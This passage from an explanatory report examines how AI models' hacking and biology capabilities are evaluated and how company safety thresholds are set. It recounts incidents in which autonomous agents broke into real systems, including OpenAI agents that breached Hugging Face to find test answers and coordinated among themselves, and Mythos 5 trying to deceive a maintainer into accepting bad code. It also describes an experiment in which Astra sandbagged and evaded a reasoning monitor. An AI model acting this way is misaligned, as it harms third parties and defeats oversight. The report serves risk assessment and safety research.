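| Company unrelated to the test | Anthropic research model | Well-known techniques | Broke in, then stopped on realising the target was real |
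| Website | Unnamed OpenAI model | Basic weakness | Found and used the site's own credentials |
| Open-source project | Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious code backed by fake identities | Maintainer refused the code |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Exposed credentials and unknown flaws | Ran code on 41 servers |

The first four break-ins required no new or complex vulnerability. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether the targets had the latest updates. These cases are good evidence that models can break into badly protected organisations, but very little evidence of whether they can break into well-protected ones.

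However, the models did the work without a person choosing or approving their steps. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of activity. Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 systems before it found one it could enter. Scanning a system takes much less effort than attacking it, so the other scans shouldn't be counted as failed attacks. Like the attacker who used AI against the firewalls, the model could keep looking until it found a target with weak defences.

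In July, Anthropic reported that 15 real systems had run the malicious package. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check whether they are dangerous. The count therefore doesn't show how many ordinary users the package would have affected. But one of the security companies leaked its credentials, so even a specialist could be vulnerable.

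The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of its July test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warned that the margin had been narrow in several cases. In the attack on the open-source project, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer to accept bad code. Patching would not have prevented this, and the attack failed because the maintainer used good judgement.

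The 19 actions don't measure how well the models can attack real targets, because the institute had not asked them to try and most runs stayed within the simulated network. A criminal who directed the same model at the same project and corrected its mistakes might have done better. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards it puts on released models, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents.

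### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its live systems. The company had a record of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had caused them. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The models had been working on ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into attacks, and had gone looking for its answers.

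Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July that investigators recovered, including the preparations on other companies' systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

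The agents used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and at least two zero-days, which are flaws with no patch available. The case differs greatly from the break-ins that relied on weak passwords, and is the strongest evidence from a real organisation that models can find new flaws and combine them into a long attack.

OpenAI said in July that the incident showed models could find new ways into real systems without access to the source code. Hugging Face's timeline qualifies this slightly, because one of the flaws let the agents read the source code of the program they were attacking, though they had to reach that point without it.

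No person directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that shared discoveries and divided up the work, although they were supposed to work separately. One agent told the others to wait while it prepared to copy some data, and they did. They also interfered with each other's work. OpenAI says that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible, but it doesn't give the cost of the attack, so it is hard to say how many criminal groups could afford to repeat it.

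Unlike the simulated company in Zero Energy, Hugging Face had people and software watching for intruders. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack and its staff stopped it, but only after the agents had spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response was slower before.

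The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and the related test CyberGym. This is reassuring about the damage, but it shows less about the limits of the agents' ability, because they were looking for test answers. An attacker with the same access who wanted to steal customers' data or demand a ransom would have behaved differently.

Hugging Face's systems don't represent those of every organisation. The company processes files that strangers upload, which it describes as an unusual exposure. A bank or a power company might offer attackers fewer ways in. The published accounts don't compare Hugging Face's defences with those of other organisations, so we can't tell from them whether it was a hard target or an average one.

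The agents broke into Hugging Face while they were failing at the test itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack, 93% were among those 198, some of which may have no solution. The test requires a model to exploit one particular flaw in one particular program, whereas against Hugging Face the agents could use any weakness they found, including other people's exposed credentials.

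## From test scores to judgements of risk

A company that looked only at its agents' ExploitGym scores would have had little reason to expect them to break into Hugging Face. Developers still have to decide, often within weeks, what protections a new model needs, and test scores are much of the evidence they have. The leading companies have written safety frameworks to guide these decisions. These policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one.

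### Which tests decide a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, so no score triggers the decision automatically. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it was still using both thresholds in November.

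In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known, severe threat. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it gave GPT-6 Astra four sets of written questions about tacit knowledge and experiments that had gone wrong. One set is the Virology Capabilities Test. The threshold for the tacit knowledge set is the score earned by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. For the others, it is roughly the score that 80% of experts fail to beat.

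| Question set | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI added that further laboratory trials might change this conclusion. It therefore treats a high knowledge score as a reason to assume danger until it has better evidence, not as proof of danger.

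In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or do all the work by itself. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical because it failed four tests. In these tests, which are closer to task tests than to exams, Astra had to predict the results of real laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. For one of them, OpenAI argues that predicting a result is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that predicts badly probably has limited ability to design. OpenAI also admits that most of the test thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra missed one fairly narrowly (0.528 against a threshold of 0.600).

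OpenAI's hacking ratings don't depend on question tests. The company has dropped the two task tests it used for its High rating, a set of capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, because models now score near the maximum on both. Its Critical rating for Astra relied on expert assessments and harder task tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The refreshed version of ExploitBench has only 20 flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

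OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses headings to separate the evaluations that count towards a rating from "additional informational assessments". The headings describe the biology evaluations that count as "used to assess" a threshold and the hacking ones as "used to inform the assessment", which suggests more room for judgement in hacking. Both GPT-6.2 models rate Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6 Astra received the same ratings.

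In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to argue its case from all the evidence. Anthropic had stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, because a predefined test might miss a new risk or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

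Anthropic used to rely more on showing that a model lacked an ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the company's original promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the ordinary protections if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current policy commits Anthropic to keep at least its existing protections for the lower of its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, so it doesn't need a new test result to justify them. The policy's table of thresholds has no entry for hacking, so a result like the one on Zero Energy would not cross any threshold in the policy, although Anthropic deals with some other risks through separate rules.

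Google DeepMind has used knowledge tests to rule out dangerous abilities. In 2025, it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such abilities in biology and related fields because the model did "not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The results it published to support this conclusion came from six multiple-choice tests.

### A knowledge test as a screening test

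In medicine, a screening test is a cheap first check that should catch nearly everyone with a disease, even if it also flags many healthy people. A knowledge test can screen AI models in a similar way. Suppose 4 out of 20 models could really help someone carry out an attack. A knowledge test would flag those 4, along with 12 others that know the material but can't use it.

Of the 16 flagged models, 4 are capable, or 25%. Before the test, a model picked at random had a 20% chance of being capable, so a flag adds only five percentage points and is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. But evaluators can rule out the four models that failed the test, because none of them is capable.

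This works only if a model needs the knowledge in the test to be capable. Suppose that one of the four capable models in the example fails. The test then flags 15 models, of which 3 are capable (20%), and doesn't flag the other 5, of which 1 is capable (also 20%). A model picked at random from all 20 has the same chance of being capable, so with just one exception the evaluators learn nothing from the test.

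A capable model can fail a knowledge test for several reasons. It might not remember a fact but be able to find it with a search tool, as Kimi K3 did when it looked up a benchmark's answers online. It might lack a document that a user could supply. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use such documents even though their training data had been filtered. A model might also work out an attack that nobody has written down, as models did on Zero Energy. Even there, the models relied on general knowledge of networks, so a test of general knowledge may be a safer screen than a test of specific attacks. Evaluators can address the first two problems by giving the model search tools and documents during the test, but then more models that lack the capability will pass too.

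A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on the WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, and a monitor that read its written reasoning then caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to.

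The more immediate problem with the strongest models is that hardly any of them fail the tests. OpenAI thinks two of its four question sets for the High threshold may have reached their limit, and may retire them. If a test flags all 20 models, the evaluators still know only that 4 of the 20 are capable, as they did before the test.

Task tests are better at establishing capability than at ruling it out, the opposite of knowledge tests. Suppose that only capable models can complete a certain task, but that just two of the four capable models manage it in the time allowed. Every model that succeeds is then capable, but so are 2 of the 18 that fail (11%). Together, the original knowledge test and this task test would rule out four models and establish that two are dangerous. Of the remaining 14, which know the material but failed the task, two are capable. The task test also depends on the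 assumption that success in the test carries over to real attacks, which would not hold if the solution had leaked or the target were very weak.

### Precaution and what it costs

Supporters of precaution would protect all of the flagged models before finding out which are capable. Let C be the cost of protecting one model and H the harm that protection would prevent if that model is capable. Protecting all 16 models costs 16C and prevents 4H, so it is worthwhile if H is more than four times C. For a biological weapon that could cause a pandemic, H might be thousands of times C, and the cost of 12 unnecessary sets of safeguards would be small by comparison.

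They also argue that waiting for better evidence isn't practical. The testers for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) had 18 days between first getting access to the model and delivering their final report. An eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's would not fit into that time, even if the laboratory and participants were ready.

OpenAI's precautions with Astra turned out to be justified. In August 2026, OpenAI had only preliminary results and could not rule out that the model was Critical for hacking, so it tightened its controls and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have spent those weeks developing the model with weaker controls.

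However, C can be large too. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. If a false alarm keeps defenders from using a model to find flaws in their own systems, some of those flaws will stay open to attackers, so the precaution can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

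A stronger objection is that a precautionary rating may become permanent. OpenAI says laboratory trials could change its biology rating, but nobody runs them for each new model, and strong models now routinely pass the question tests that triggered the rating. If no likely result would lower the rating, readers learn little from it about the particular model. Supporters can reply that the existing trials don't justify lowering the rating, because Active Site's result was too imprecise to exclude a large uplift and later models give better advice.

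### Thresholds that nobody explains

Some critics of the companies' reports complain of almost the opposite, that developers have been too quick to dismiss high scores. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create biological threats, and so had not reached its High threshold. On three of its four biology tests, o3 had matched or beaten the human experts, and on the fourth it was approaching the maximum score. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have led it to conclude that a model had reached the threshold.

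The critics found similar gaps elsewhere. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons. It published "thresholds" for many individual tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones mattered to the decision. Google DeepMind gave no human scores to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On hacking, OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them.

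A score of 70% on these exercises doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. But the critics argue that a company can't use a test to rule out danger unless some score would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Doing so anyway would be like declaring all 20 models in the screening example safe, including the 16 that the test flagged.

The companies have a reasonable defence on the biology scores. Active Site's trial used models from that period and found no clear uplift, so a company that had treated expert-level answers as proof of danger would have claimed more than the evidence supported. But the companies made their decisions in early 2025, before they had the trial's results, so the results don't excuse the missing explanations.

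OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra answers part of the criticism by giving a threshold for each test and explaining where it came from. But the report doesn't explain why a model that outscores most experts on written questions would also meaningfully help a novice in a laboratory, or specify how many of the four thresholds a model must pass. Astra passed three when OpenAI counted refusals as correct and two when it counted them as wrong.

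Anthropic answers that precise thresholds soon go out of date, so a careful overall argument is better. This is fair for tests that models outgrow within a year. But an outsider can check a number more easily than an argument, and a company that chooses its evidence afterwards has more freedom to reach the conclusion it wants. Anthropic is trying to limit that freedom by having outside reviewers read nearly complete versions of its Risk Reports and publish their disagreements. Its policy requires this review only in some cases, mainly when a report has important passages removed and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

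### Failures caused by the test

Others worry more about task tests, because a model may fail when evaluators haven't brought out its best performance. The effect can be large on AI research tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of such tasks. METR had previously got 0.51 on the same part from an older model, Sonnet 3.6, although Anthropic warned that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on another AI research test, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

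Neither test involved attacks, but evaluators who test hacking also have to choose the model's tools, number of attempts and budget. Some models on AISI's ranges were still making progress when their budget ran out.

Refusals can lower a score just as much. OpenAI's tacit knowledge test has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16, so its score is 63% if those 16 count as wrong and 90% if they count as right. It would need 10 of them to reach the 80% threshold. Astra got 86% of the 44 questions it fully answered right, and at that rate it would get about 14 of the other 16 right and pass comfortably. OpenAI's method therefore slightly favours the model, but it probably gives the correct result here, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

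SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. An early version without OpenAI's separate filters rarely refused requests on one sensitive benchmark. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A score that counts refusals as failures could have dropped to zero between the two versions, even if the model's knowledge of biology was unchanged.

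Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise a model's score. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse did slightly better than the ordinary model on two of the biological prediction tests, but worse on another (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI reported the better of the two scores, which is sensible because an attacker would also use whichever version worked best.

The best reply to these worries is that attackers have limited time and skill too. If a specialist team needs months to build the scaffold that makes a model succeed, the result may not show much about what an ordinary criminal could do. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has aimed to match elicitation to the effort the company expects from potential attackers, and it dropped an earlier rule that set elicitation at 1% of computing power. But the company has to guess who the attackers will be. A government may put in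 far more effort than a criminal group, and attackers can keep improving their methods for months after the evaluators have finished.

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Weak elicitation would not undermine the Critical rating for hacking, because the model succeeded anyway. But weak elicitation could undermine the conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology, which depends on four failures that better tools or more attempts might have turned into successes.

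### From ability to harm

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, argue that even a perfect measurement of ability would not be a measurement of risk. They point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies a hazard and helps with part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably.

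Whether attackers adopt a technique also depends on how much money it saves, whether it lets them attack many victims at once, how much expertise it needs, and whether it helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people it enables to carry out attacks they couldn't before. For example, 10 groups that each cause £100 million of damage do as much harm as 10,000 people who each cause £100,000. A test of the most advanced hacking skills might give warning of the danger from the 10 groups but miss the danger from the 10,000 people.

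Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails cheaply, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation's count of phishing fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. This suggests that writing the emails was not what limited the attackers. Some scammers may even prefer unconvincing emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them.

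Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested chatbots as assistants to a human hacker. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical jobs, worded as an ordinary user might write them, and checked the answers by looking for expected terms or running the code. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each agreed to help with at least 90% of the requests. The first two gave correct answers a little over half the time, and Gemini a third of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because the chatbots sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill, but did not greatly reduce costs or let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

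The main counterargument is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt. Broad capability tests can give early warning, while an assessment based on attackers' current habits may be reassuring only until those habits change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to choose what to test.

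Later events have supported both sides. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned that the risk would rise if building AI agents no longer took custom scaffolds and great skill. By 2026, RAND could solve its hacking challenges with an agent that anyone can buy, for less than $20. A judgement of moderate risk from early 2025 would have been a poor guide to the following year, while tests of more advanced abilities than attackers were then using would have given useful warning. On the other hand, the attacker who got into 600 firewalls needed only weak passwords and a way to work at scale. A test of whether a model can find zero-days would not have predicted that attack, but it fits two of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's factors, scale and low expertise.

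The companies' thresholds already include some of these factors, though unevenly. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons specify the attacker as either someone with a basic technical background or a well-funded team. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking specifies a hardened target, but not the attacker or the cost of the attack. A model that made attacks on badly protected organisations ten times cheaper would not reach that threshold, even if many criminals used it.
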